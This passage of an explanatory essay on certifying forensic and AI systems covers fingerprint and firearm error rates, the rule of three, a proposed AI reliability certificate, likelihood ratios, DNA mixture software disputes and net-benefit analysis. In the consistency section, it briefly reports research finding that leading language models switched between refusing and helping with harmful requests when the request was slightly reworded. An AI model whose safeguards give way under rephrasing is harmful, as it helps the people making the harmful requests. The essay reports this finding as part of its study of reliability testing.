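The FBI Laboratory and its collaborators published the larger one in 2011. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. To make the non-matching pairs realistically hard, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close lookalikes. The examiners made six false identifications in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different sources. That is one in 604, with an upper limit of one in 306. Their other error rate was much higher. Of 5,969 same-source comparisons in which they considered the crime-scene print good enough to identify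 someone, they wrongly ruled out a match in 450, or 7.5%. (They called another 1,856 inconclusive, which a later section takes up.)

In the second study, by the Miami-Dade police, examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons. The observed rate was 4.2% (one in 24), and the upper confidence limit was 5.4% (one in 18). The observed rate is under PCAST's 5% ceiling and the limit is over it, so the outcome depends on which one is used. The Miami-Dade researchers thought 35 of the 42 might be clerical errors, and leaving those out would lower the limit to one in 73. PCAST objected to excluding errors after the results were known, and a clerical error in a real case could also send someone to prison.

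Brandon Garrett, a law professor, then told newspaper readers that a study had shown "a 1 in 18 error rate" for fingerprint comparison. Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist, called this ridiculous. Kaye, the critic of PCAST's 5% rule, agreed with Champod in *On a “Ridiculous” Estimate of an “Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons”* (2016). One in 18 was the upper confidence limit, which is pessimistic by design, so quoting it as the error rate exaggerates the problem. Garrett had also picked the worse of the two studies. But Kaye added that the limit allows only for sampling error, and he thought that applying the results to real casework was a larger source of uncertainty. One in 18 is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate, and the true rate in casework could still be higher. Reporting the observed rate next to the limit would help readers avoid mistaking the limit for the estimate,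 but it would not account for the uncertainty about casework.

Even as a measure of sampling error, PCAST's limits are probably too narrow. The usual formula treats each comparison as an independent trial. But Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, point out that each examiner in the FBI study judged many pairs and many examiners judged each pair, so one careless examiner or deceptive pair can produce several errors. When they reanalyzed the data using a simulation of the experiment that allowed for these connections, the error rates stayed about the same but the intervals became much wider.

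Suppose 180 examiners each give 20 answers, for a total of 3,600. If the correlation between answers from the same examiner is only 0.05, the effective number of independent answers is 3,600 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 1,850. Examiners do seem to differ in how often they make errors. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), an FBI study of 173 examiners, found that a limited number of them made most of the errors. The false positive rate for bullets was 0.66%, with a confidence interval from 0.31% to 1.42% that allows each examiner to have a different error rate.

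AI developers can make the same mistake by writing ten versions of one question and counting them as ten independent trials.

### The rule of three

A perfect score needs a confidence limit too. Suppose a system has a true failure rate p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

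Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, no failures in n trials supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The FBI researchers retested some of the fingerprint examiners in their study about seven months later and found no false identifications in 476 conclusive comparisons of different-source prints. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/476, or 0.63%, which matches the limit of one in 160 that PCAST reported. No errors in 476 comparisons therefore supports a weaker claim than six errors in 3,628.

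To support a claim of one failure in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. A developer with 10,000 clean trials has shown only that the failure rate is below one in 3,300. Developers can run millions of trials if a computer can generate the cases and check the answers. When each trial requires a patient with a confirmed diagnosis, or a pedestrian in front of a moving car, they cannot run enough trials to support such a claim by direct testing.

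### Levy and Perl's certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want to bring such limits into AI regulation anyway. They complain that the main AI laws and frameworks require developers to keep risk acceptable without putting a number on it. In aviation, by contrast, a safety-critical system such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

The proposal has two stages. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then has to show, by sampling, that an upper limit on the failure rate is no higher than that probability. One advantage of separating the stages is that officials would have to decide in public how many failures to tolerate, which is a value judgment, before anyone could tune the answer to suit a product. The tests don't require access to the model's internals, so an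 outside body could repeat them.

The sampling uses two existing tools. The first, RoMA, takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

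The bell curve is supposed to overcome the limit set by the rule of three by predicting failures too rare to observe. Levy and Perl cite a test on small collision-avoidance networks in which RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer. On a language model given text with random typing errors, it was off by 0.17 percentage points. That error is small enough for most purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion. A few thousand samples can show that the middle of a distribution looks normal but reveal almost nothing about its extreme tail.

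Hoeffding's inequality then makes the target unreachable. The margin it adds at 99% confidence is:

√(ln(100) ÷ 2n)

For the margin alone to be as small as one in a billion, n must be about 2.3 × 10^18. At a million images a second, that would take some 73,000 years. Counting failures directly would need 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which is 500 million times fewer. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, and their worked example, an automatic braking system, is a proof of concept with no measured failure rate. For targets nearer one in a hundred, the required sample size is manageable, and the framework could be useful.

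A larger problem is that gRoMA starts only from inputs that the model already classifies correctly. A braking system that fails to recognize 10% of pedestrians in clear photographs could therefore get an excellent score, because the test would exclude those photographs. The certificate measures how stable the correct answers are, so a regulator would also need ordinary sensitivity and specificity.

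The normal distribution also fails for some important uses, including language models whose input contains random typing errors. Levy and Perl suggest that the certifier could then redefine the range of inputs, for example by replacing words with others of similar meaning. This makes the calculation work, but the certificate no longer covers typing errors, which users will still make.

Every confidence limit depends on the trials resembling actual use. Levy and Perl say that if conditions change materially, the certified rate no longer holds. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points more than IDx-DR detected in the clinics. More laboratory images would have narrowed the confidence interval around 97% without revealing the drop. A later section covers why such drops happen.

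### One attempt or fifty

Most tests score a single attempt at each case, while people use many AI systems repeatedly. If a system succeeds at 98% of tasks and its failures are independent, the chance that it completes 50 tasks without a failure is 0.98^50, or about 36%. It would need to succeed at about 99.9% of tasks to have a 95% chance of completing all 50. By the rule of three, showing that success rate would take roughly 3,000 trials without a failure.

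Failures are often not independent, and a score based on one attempt per task cannot show whether they are. One system might always fail the same two tasks in every hundred, while another might have a 2% chance of failing any task on each attempt. Both score 98%. A business that repeats one task every day could rely on the first system after checking that it can do that task, but the second would eventually fail, whatever the task. A certifier has to run the same cases several times to tell the two systems apart.

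Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 fingerprint examiners on pairs of prints they had judged about seven months before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. Four of the pairs had originally led to false identifications, and none of the examiners responsible made the same mistake again. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that some errors are one-off lapses that a second, independent look would catch.

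Language models can be inconsistent too. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing a harmful request and helping with it 5% to 20% of the time when the form of the request changed slightly. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested consistency on easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They gave 18 models 544 prompts, arranged in families of four closely related variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

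The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had gotten it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd. This selection lowers the scores, so they do not measure how often the models fail at easy tasks in general. It does not explain the gap between one attempt and many, because both figures come from the same questions. The 544 prompts also form only 136 families, so sampling error on a consistency score near 86% could be as much as six points either way, and some of the differences among the top five may be due to chance.

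Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. If a certifier set one consistency target for text and another for images, and tested enough separate families in each to calculate confidence limits, it could reasonably approve a model for repeated work on text but not on images.

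## The case for calibrated strength of evidence

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on a cut-off that somebody has to choose. Many forensic statisticians think neither the examiner nor the machine should choose it. They want a method to report how strongly its result favors one explanation over another, and to leave the decision to the court. A certifier would then check whether the reported strengths are right, and would not need a yes-or-no error rate.

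The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false

A ratio of 100 means the result is 100 times more probable if, say, the suspect left the DNA than if somebody else did. A ratio of 1 favors neither side, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. An introductory book from the University of Dundee notes that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes and the UK's Forensic Science Regulator both endorse this way of evaluating evidence.

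### What a cut-off throws away

If we treat systems B and C as one system with two cut-offs, the cut-offs divide patients into three groups by score, each with its own likelihood ratio.

| Score | Share of sick patients | Share of healthy people | Likelihood ratio | Chance of disease at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above C's cut-off | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 50% |
| Between the two cut-offs | 40% | 4.5% | 8.9 | 8% |
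| Below B's cut-off | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 0.1% |

System B gives the first two groups the same "yes." That output has a likelihood ratio of 18, which is too low for the patients with high scores and too high for the rest. A doctor who saw each group's ratio could send the first group straight to a specialist and give the second a cheap follow-up test.

The last column comes from the odds form of Bayes' rule, which Kaye used in his critique of the 5% rule. It multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 1%, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, and a ratio of 100 turns them into 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%. At the clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same ratio turns odds of 1 to 4 into 25 to 1, or 96%. The system reports 100 in both places, while the doctor supplies the starting odds.

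In court, the starting odds of guilt depend on the alibi, the motive and the other witnesses. A DNA analyst knows little about these and should not judge them. The likelihood ratio lets the analyst assess the strength of the DNA evidence without giving an opinion on guilt.

### Scoring the ratios

A system is calibrated if the ratios it reports are correct. For example, it should report a ratio of 100 100 times as often when the claim is true as when it is false. If a test uses equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, about 100 of every 101 results with that ratio should come from matching pairs.

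The standard score is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. It comes from research on speaker recognition, and van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give the formula:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over matching pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over non-matching pairs]

Here LR is the reported likelihood ratio, and the penalties are in bits. A perfect system scores 0. A system that always reports 1 scores 1, because its penalty for every pair is log₂(2) = 1 bit. Reporting 10 for a pair that does not match carries a penalty of log₂(11), or about 3.5 bits, and reporting 1,000 carries a penalty of log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits.

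Honest reporting minimizes the total penalty. Suppose a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs produces 11 results for which the correct ratio is 10, so ten come from matching pairs and one from a non-matching pair. Reporting 10 each time incurs a penalty of 0.14 bits for each matching pair and 3.5 bits for the non-matching pair, or 4.8 bits in total. Exaggerating the ratio to 1,000 nearly eliminates the penalty for the matching pairs, but the penalty for the non-matching pair raises the total to 10 bits. Reporting 1 out of caution gives a total of 11 bits.

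Cllr also detects poor calibration, which error rates miss. System B scores 0.38 when it reports a likelihood ratio of 18 for "yes" and 0.11 for "no". If the developer relabels every "yes" as 1,000, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the score worsens to 0.49. To separate calibration from discrimination, analysts replace the reported ratios with the ones that score best on the test data, while keeping the results in the same order. The remaining score of 0.38 comes from imperfect discrimination between matching and non-matching pairs. The other 0.11 of the score comes from poor calibration, which a developer can often repair without rebuilding the system.

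A certifier needs both parts. A system that always reports 1 is perfectly calibrated and completely useless.

Nobody has established what counts as a good Cllr. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated and semi-automated systems and found that 80 reported one. The best scores on different datasets ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 in speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 in face comparison. A score of 1.66 is worse than a system would get by reporting a likelihood ratio of 1 every time. They could not tell how much of this variation came from the systems and how much from the test data, so they recommend shared public datasets. A rule requiring "Cllr below 0.3" would be another single pass mark, and passing would still depend on how hard the test was. Cllr also penalizes misleading evidence equally in both directions, and a later section discusses whether the two kinds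 of error deserve equal weight.

### DNA mixture software

Well-preserved DNA from one person is fairly easy to interpret. Laboratories can now get a profile from a few skin cells, but such samples often contain DNA from several people. The analyst sees a chart of peaks. Each peak may be a genetic variant from any of the contributors, or it may be noise. Variants from someone who left very little DNA may not appear.

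Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how well different combinations of contributors explain the peaks. The analyst usually enters the number of contributors, the two explanations to compare and how common each variant is in the relevant population. The software then produces a likelihood ratio. STRmix and TrueAllele are the most widely used programs in the United States.

Before using a program in casework, a laboratory tests it on mixtures of known composition. The FBI's standards require these mixtures to vary in the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and the proportions. True contributors should get high ratios, people who did not contribute should get ratios below 1, and both sets of ratios should move toward 1 as the DNA becomes scarcer. The laboratory's technical leader then approves the method. Outside auditors check that the laboratory has done each required type of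 study, but they have no way to judge in the audit how well the software performed.

*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), the result of a years-long NIST review, calls probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting DNA mixtures. But the review found that the published validation data lacked the detail an outsider would need to judge the method's reliability. Several laboratories offered to show NIST their data privately. The reviewers declined because the public still could not have checked the data and would have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

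They also concluded that "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for a sample, so nobody can check a reported ratio against a correct value. Calibration can still be tested across many samples, just as a forecaster's record over hundreds of days shows whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance. Butler and colleagues accept calibration as a test of the software, and some recent studies have measured it. But published evidence on calibration is fairly new in DNA analysis, the field where courts see likelihood ratios most often. Van Lierop and colleagues found that none of the DNA publications in their review, which ran to October 2022, reported a Cllr.

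### Two programs, one sample

The best-known disagreement between the programs comes from a California drug case in which the defense asked for DNA tests on the packages. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) compares the results for one package. STRmix reported a ratio of 24 in favor of the defendant not having contributed DNA. TrueAllele's ratio, also in his favor, was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. The programs therefore differed on the strength of the evidence by a factor of at least 50,000.

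Thompson attributed the gap to differences in the programs' models and settings, and to an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some points in the profile. He concluded that the ratios rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions". Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) replied in a commentary on his article that the gap arose because the programs had received different data. Perlin's company makes TrueAllele. TrueAllele used 210 peaks, whereas STRmix used 24 because the laboratory had first discarded peaks below a set height.

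They then reran STRmix with different minimum peak heights. The ratio in the defendant's favor was 3.35 at the strictest setting and 30.5 million at one of the loosest. At the setting closest to TrueAllele's it was 4.8 million, so their explanation for the gap is convincing. But the reruns also support Thompson's wider point, since changing one laboratory setting changed the strength of the evidence by a factor of nine million. The ratio also fell from 30.5 million to 4.8 million when the number of peaks rose from 38 to 54, although the commentary suggests that more data should give a stronger result.

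The choice did little harm in this case, because prosecutors dropped the more serious charge and the defendant accepted a plea agreement. A larger comparison, *A tale of two PG systems* (Greenspoon et al., 2024), ran both programs on 48 mock samples and compared 152 pairs of ratings. About half of the pairs were within a factor of 100 of each other, and about a quarter differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. The programs still reached the same conclusion (for, against or inconclusive) in about 91% of comparisons, and reached opposite conclusions in two.

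In a four-person mixture with a degraded minor contributor, STRmix gave a ratio of more than a million in favor and TrueAllele gave more than ten million against, so at least one result was badly misleading. The disagreements were concentrated among people who had left less than 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA. Another study, cited by Butler and colleagues, compared settings from eight laboratories and found that the differences hardly mattered once a contributor had left roughly 100 to 150 picograms. A certifier could reasonably approve the software for amounts above a threshold near that range and demand much more evidence for smaller amounts.

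### Whose ratio is it?

Two NIST statisticians had already attacked the theory behind these reports. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, accept that Bayes' rule tells people how to update their own beliefs. But the ratio in the rule has to be the juror's own, and they argue that nothing in the theory justifies substituting an expert's. (Iyer later worked on the NIST review as well.)

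Their point is easiest to see in the bottom half of the ratio. "Somebody else left the DNA" covers many possible people, and the probability of the result is an average over all of them, weighted by how plausible each one is. Suppose a partial profile would match one unrelated person in a million but one brother in a hundred. If the defendant's brother could not have been there, the ratio is a million. A juror who thinks there is a 10% chance that the brother left the DNA, assuming the defendant did not, should use a different figure:

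1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.000001) ≈ 1,000

The expert cannot know which weights the juror has in mind. Experts can also reasonably choose different statistical models. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to report the range of ratios that reasonable models produce, first under strict assumptions and then under progressively looser ones.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, reject as a straw man the idea that jurors must adopt the expert's likelihood ratio, which they say nobody has ever proposed. The expert explains how she arrived at the ratio, the other side cross-examines her, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies it. They argue that a ratio describes a state of knowledge, so it has no true value to be uncertain about. In their view, calibration and validation studies show whether experts' ratios are appropriate.

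They are right that the law leaves jurors free to weigh the evidence, but a juror cannot adjust a figure of 1.2 million for a peak threshold that nobody mentioned. The two sides are also closer than they sound, since Gittelson and colleagues agree that testing how much a ratio depends on the assumptions is good practice. A court or accreditor could require that test in every report. In the California case, it would have shown a range from about 3 to 30 million, which is much more informative than the single figure of 24.

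### Ratios too large to check

If a system is calibrated, a ratio of at least a billion must be at least a billion times more common among true contributors than among other people. At most 100% of true contributors can receive such a ratio, so at most one in a billion other people can. By the rule of three, confirming this takes about three billion independent comparisons without a failure.

Real tests are far too small to check the largest likelihood ratios reported in casework. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014) compared profiles from real cases with those of people who had not contributed DNA. In millions of comparisons, there were no false positives with ratios above roughly 1,000. That is good evidence for ratios in the thousands, and perhaps up to a million. The ratios reported in those cases went up to about 10^23, some ten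 trillion times the number of people alive.

Statisticians can get more from limited data by deliberately simulating the rare profiles that would produce a high ratio and giving them less weight. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* lists studies of STRmix that used this technique or large numbers of non-contributors. But the simulation relies on assumptions about how DNA profiles arise, so it is a better check of the arithmetic than of those assumptions.

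The exact size of an enormous ratio doesn't matter for most verdicts. If a laboratory swaps two samples once in 10,000 cases, that risk matters more than the difference between a ratio of a billion and one of 10^23. A sensible rule would cap reported ratios at the level that tests can support. Some laboratories instead report only ratios of at least a million, which are the hardest to check.

A correct ratio may also be an answer to the wrong question. Butler and colleagues imagine a chef stabbed in a hotel kitchen, perhaps by a coworker. The coworker's DNA on the knife could produce a huge ratio, but anyone who cooks with that knife might leave DNA on it. The jury wants to know how the DNA got there, but the software only compares explanations of whose it is.

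### Good on average, wrong for some

Suppose a program reports a ratio of 100 for 1,010 test comparisons, 1,000 with true contributors and 10 with non-contributors. Because the full test has equal numbers of both types of comparison, the ratio is perfectly calibrated. Suppose we then group the samples by amount of DNA, with equal numbers of both types in each group.

| Samples reported as 100 | True contributors | Others | Ratio they deserve |
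|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of DNA | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Very little DNA | 100 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

In this example, a program with an excellent average score would overstate the evidence ninefold against a defendant whose case depends on a trace of DNA. Van Lierop and colleagues point out that a poor calibration score does not identify the kind of evidence that a system overstates, and here the average would not even reveal a problem. Certifiers therefore need separate results for each important kind of sample, and for each population group if the reference data differ. Each of these categories needs enough test cases to give a meaningful confidence limit, so the cost of testing rises quickly.

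### What jurors hear

Jurors can misread even a well-calibrated ratio. The classic mistake is to hear "1,000 times more probable if the defendant left the DNA" as "1,000 to 1 that the defendant left it". If the other evidence leaves 10,000 equally plausible people, including the defendant, a ratio of 1,000 raises the probability that the defendant left the DNA to only about 9%. Some laboratories use phrases such as "strong support" instead, but Lund and Iyer note that nobody can multiply odds by a phrase.

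Gittelson and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. They hold that the strength of evidence is a likelihood ratio whatever words the expert uses, and they welcome suggestions for better wording. Researchers have not yet established which presentation jurors understand best. This is a good reason to test the wording of reports as well as the software, but a poor reason to return to yes-or-no answers, since a reported "match" is at least as easy to misunderstand.

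### AI systems that output probabilities

Many AI systems output a probability, which already includes a base rate. Suppose a model trained at the clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, gives a patient a 50% chance of having it. The odds have gone from 1 to 4 to even, so the likelihood ratio is 4. In the screening program, where the base rate is 1%, the same ratio gives a probability of about 4%. A hospital that took the 50% at face value would be wrong by a factor of more than ten. Developers should therefore report the base rate behind their probabilities, or report the ratio itself. (The conversion also assumes that sick and healthy patients look the same in both places, which a later section questions.)

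The same scoring applies directly to AI systems. At even starting odds, a likelihood ratio of LR gives a probability of LR ÷ (1 + LR), and the Cllr penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the true hypothesis. Machine learning developers call this penalty log loss and often train models to minimize it. A certifier can calculate it from a model's outputs and the correct answers, without access to the model's internals.

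The results for face comparison show that calibration cannot be assumed. A raw similarity score of 0.95 is neither a probability nor a likelihood ratio until someone has compared such scores with known answers, on images like those the system will process in use. The same applies to a language model's stated confidence of 95%. Where an AI system acts on its own, like an automatic brake, no judge or doctor supplies the starting odds, so the developer still has to choose a cut-off and the certifier has to examine the resulting errors.

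### Proposed Rule 707

American courts have considered a rule for machine-generated evidence, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. If a party offered such evidence without an expert witness, the judge would have to find that the output meets the reliability requirements of Rule 702, which governs human experts. The rule would exempt the output of "basic scientific instruments."

The federal judiciary's rules committee published the draft for comment in August 2025. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice considered it too broad, while the Justice Department said that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem. The American Bar Association also called it redundant. Others feared that it would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence with no expert to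 question. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She suggested narrowing the rule to "computer-generated conclusions".

In May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to advance the draft, and in June the committee above it sent the draft back for further study. The advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for fall 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

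The draft would have changed little for DNA software, because an analyst normally makes the important choices and presents the result in court. It also sets no requirement for calibration or any other performance measure. A judge applying it to an AI system's output would still have to decide, case by case, what evidence of reliability is enough.

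## The case for weighing the consequences of errors

A likelihood ratio does not determine what to do, and in a mass screening program somebody has to decide that in advance for everyone. Decision analysts think a certifier should consider a system good enough if using it does more good than the alternatives, which include testing nobody and treating everybody. Sensitivity and specificity are not enough to determine this, because neither measures how bad an error is. The certifier also has to state how many false alarms one detection is worth.

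### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a method that needs only one extra number. Ask a doctor for the lowest probability of disease at which she would still act, for example by ordering a biopsy, and call it t. For a patient whose probability is exactly t, acting and waiting are equally good, so the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm:

t × benefit of acting on a sick patient = (1 − t) × harm of acting on a healthy one

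The harm of a false alarm is therefore t ÷ (1 − t) times the benefit of a detection. If t is 10%, a false alarm does one ninth as much harm as a detection does good, so the doctor will accept up to nine false alarms to find one sick patient. If t is 2%, she will accept up to 49.

Net benefit counts the detections and subtracts the false alarms at this exchange rate. For n people tested:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

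At a base rate of 1%, whether system B or C is better depends on t. When t is 10%, B scores 0.009 − 0.0495 ÷ 9 = 0.0035 and C scores about 0.0045, so C is better. When t is 2%, B is better, with a score of 0.0080 to C's 0.0049. Scores are in detections per person, so a score of 0.0035 is as good as finding 350 sick people in every 100,000 with no false alarms. The table gives scores per 100,000 people.

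| t | False alarms worth one detection | A (flag nobody) | B | C | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 0 | 895 | 500 | 901 |
| 2% | 49 | 0 | 799 | 490 | −1,020 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 350 | 445 | −10,000 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 | −338 | 376 | −23,750 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | −4,050 | 5 | −98,000 |

B and C swap ranks when t is about 8%. Moving from C to B adds about 11 false alarms for each extra detection, so the choice depends on whether 11 is too many. The bottom row ranks the systems in the same order as accuracy does, because accuracy in effect sets t at 50%.

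According to *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026), a system beats flagging nobody exactly when its positive predictive value is higher than t, and beats flagging everybody exactly when the disease rate among the people it clears is lower than t. B's positive predictive value is about 15% and the disease rate among the people it clears is about 0.1%, so B beats both defaults at any t between those figures, although C is better than B when t is above 8%.

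People easily forget to compare a model with flagging everybody. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) considers a hypothetical 100 men with high levels of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. Urologists would normally biopsy all of them, and 25 have an aggressive cancer. With a new marker, urologists would biopsy only 72, sparing 25 men an unnecessary procedure but missing three of the cancers. At a t of 10%, using the marker is slightly worse than biopsying everyone, with a net benefit of 16.4 per 100 men compared with 16.7. At 20%, using the marker is better, with 9.5 compared with 6.25. The marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% are the same in both cases.

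Net benefit also falls when a system's probabilities are wrong. If a developer divided every predicted risk by ten, the area under the ROC curve would not change, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and probably decline the biopsy.

### The minimum standard

A system is better than nothing if its net benefit is above zero, which means:

base rate × sensitivity > (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × t ÷ (1 − t)

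Rearranging gives a minimum standard:

sensitivity ÷ false positive rate > [(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a "yes", which Kaye used to argue against PCAST's 5% rule. The right side depends only on where and why people use the system. If the base rate is 1% and t is 10%, the minimum ratio is 99 ÷ 9 = 11. B has a ratio of 18 and C has 100, so both pass. If t is 20%, the minimum rises to about 25, and only C passes.

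Developers can calculate the minimum acceptable performance before they collect any data. Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner (2007), in *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers*, argued that even the first studies of a screening marker should test for the lowest sensitivity and specificity that would justify continuing. Developers must then state the base rate and the consequences of errors at the start, when enthusiasm is highest. Kerr (2021), in *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*, works through three examples.

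| What a "yes" leads to | Base rate | Exchange rate | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy after surgery for stage 1 colon cancer | 10% | t = 30% | 3.9 |
| Extra mammograms between routine screenings | 0.15% | 250 women per cancer found | 2.7 |
| Surgery to look for ovarian cancer | 0.025% | 9 unnecessary operations per cancer found | 444 |

The exchange rate for colon cancer comes from existing practice. Doctors routinely give chemotherapy to stage 3 patients, who would otherwise have a 30% risk of recurrence, so t cannot be higher than 30%. Setting t at 30% gives the strictest standard. Under that standard, a marker with perfect sensitivity would fail if it flagged more than 26% of the patients whose cancer would not return.

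For the mammograms, Kerr supposes that a panel of experts will accept 500 extra scans, two for each of 250 women, to find one cancer. A marker with a 5% false positive rate then needs a sensitivity of only 13%. Finding even 13% of cancers is an improvement because these women would otherwise have no scan until their next routine appointment, but no regulator would choose that pass mark by instinct.

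At the other extreme, an ovarian cancer test with 80% sensitivity needs a specificity above 99.8%. Slides from EDRN (2020), a US research network on the early detection of cancer, list five specificities from 90% to 99.8% and describe them all as seeming suitably high, although the false positive rate varies 50-fold. In 1989, two researchers proposed the exchange rate used here, a limit of ten operations per cancer found, and a large British screening trial used the same limit in its patient consent.

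Kerr then considers giving women with a positive marker an ultrasound scan before anyone operates. This lowers the marker's minimum ratio from 444 to 10.6, so at 80% sensitivity its false positive rate can be as high as 7.5%. The calculation assumes that the marker's errors are independent of the scan's, which Kerr calls a big assumption. As with the antibody tests, how accurate a system must be depends on what happens after a positive result.

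### Who sets the exchange rate?

Critics can fairly ask what entitles a regulator to decide that one missed cancer is as bad as nine needless biopsies, or how many wrongful arrests are justified to catch one burglar. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that weighting errors this way depends on the ethically controversial assumption that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of the health system.

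Decision analysts reply that every pass mark already implies an exchange rate between detections and false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, a 95% accuracy mark approves C and rejects B, which implies that one detection is worth less than about 11 false alarms. The FDA's minimums for antibody tests imply a rate too. Where 5% of people have antibodies, a test that only just passes is worth acting on by itself if t is below 49%. Setting t at 49% means that wrongly telling somebody that they have antibodies is about as bad as failing to tell somebody who does. The FDA probably never intended that rate, but if it had published one, people could have objected to it.

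The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains that the law requires the agency to weigh benefits against risks, and lists the consequences of false positives and false negatives among the risks. In criminal law, William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that ratio sets t for a conviction at about 91%.

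The reply works against a regulator who would rather not choose, but it is weaker against one who refuses to trade one kind of error against the other. A legislature might limit wrongful arrests however many burglars a system catches, because it thinks the state owes something to each innocent person. Net benefit doesn't account for that obligation, since it adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Adding them up is easiest to defend in screening, where any participant might be the one whose cancer the test finds. When police use face recognition, the innocent person who is stopped suffers all the harm from the error, and most of the benefit goes to other people. To address this, a certifier could require a positive net benefit and also set a maximum false positive rate. The public could then see how many detections are lost because of the limit.

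Another problem is that people disagree about t, sometimes enormously. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered 75 patients and 50 health professionals a choice between two CT scans for bowel cancer. The standard scan had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The other had 95% sensitivity, and the researchers lowered its specificity step by step to find when each participant would switch back to the standard scan. At a base rate of 0.2%, the median professional accepted 1,250 extra false positives for each extra cancer found. The median patient accepted 4,250, the most the researchers offered, and 38% of patients never switched back.

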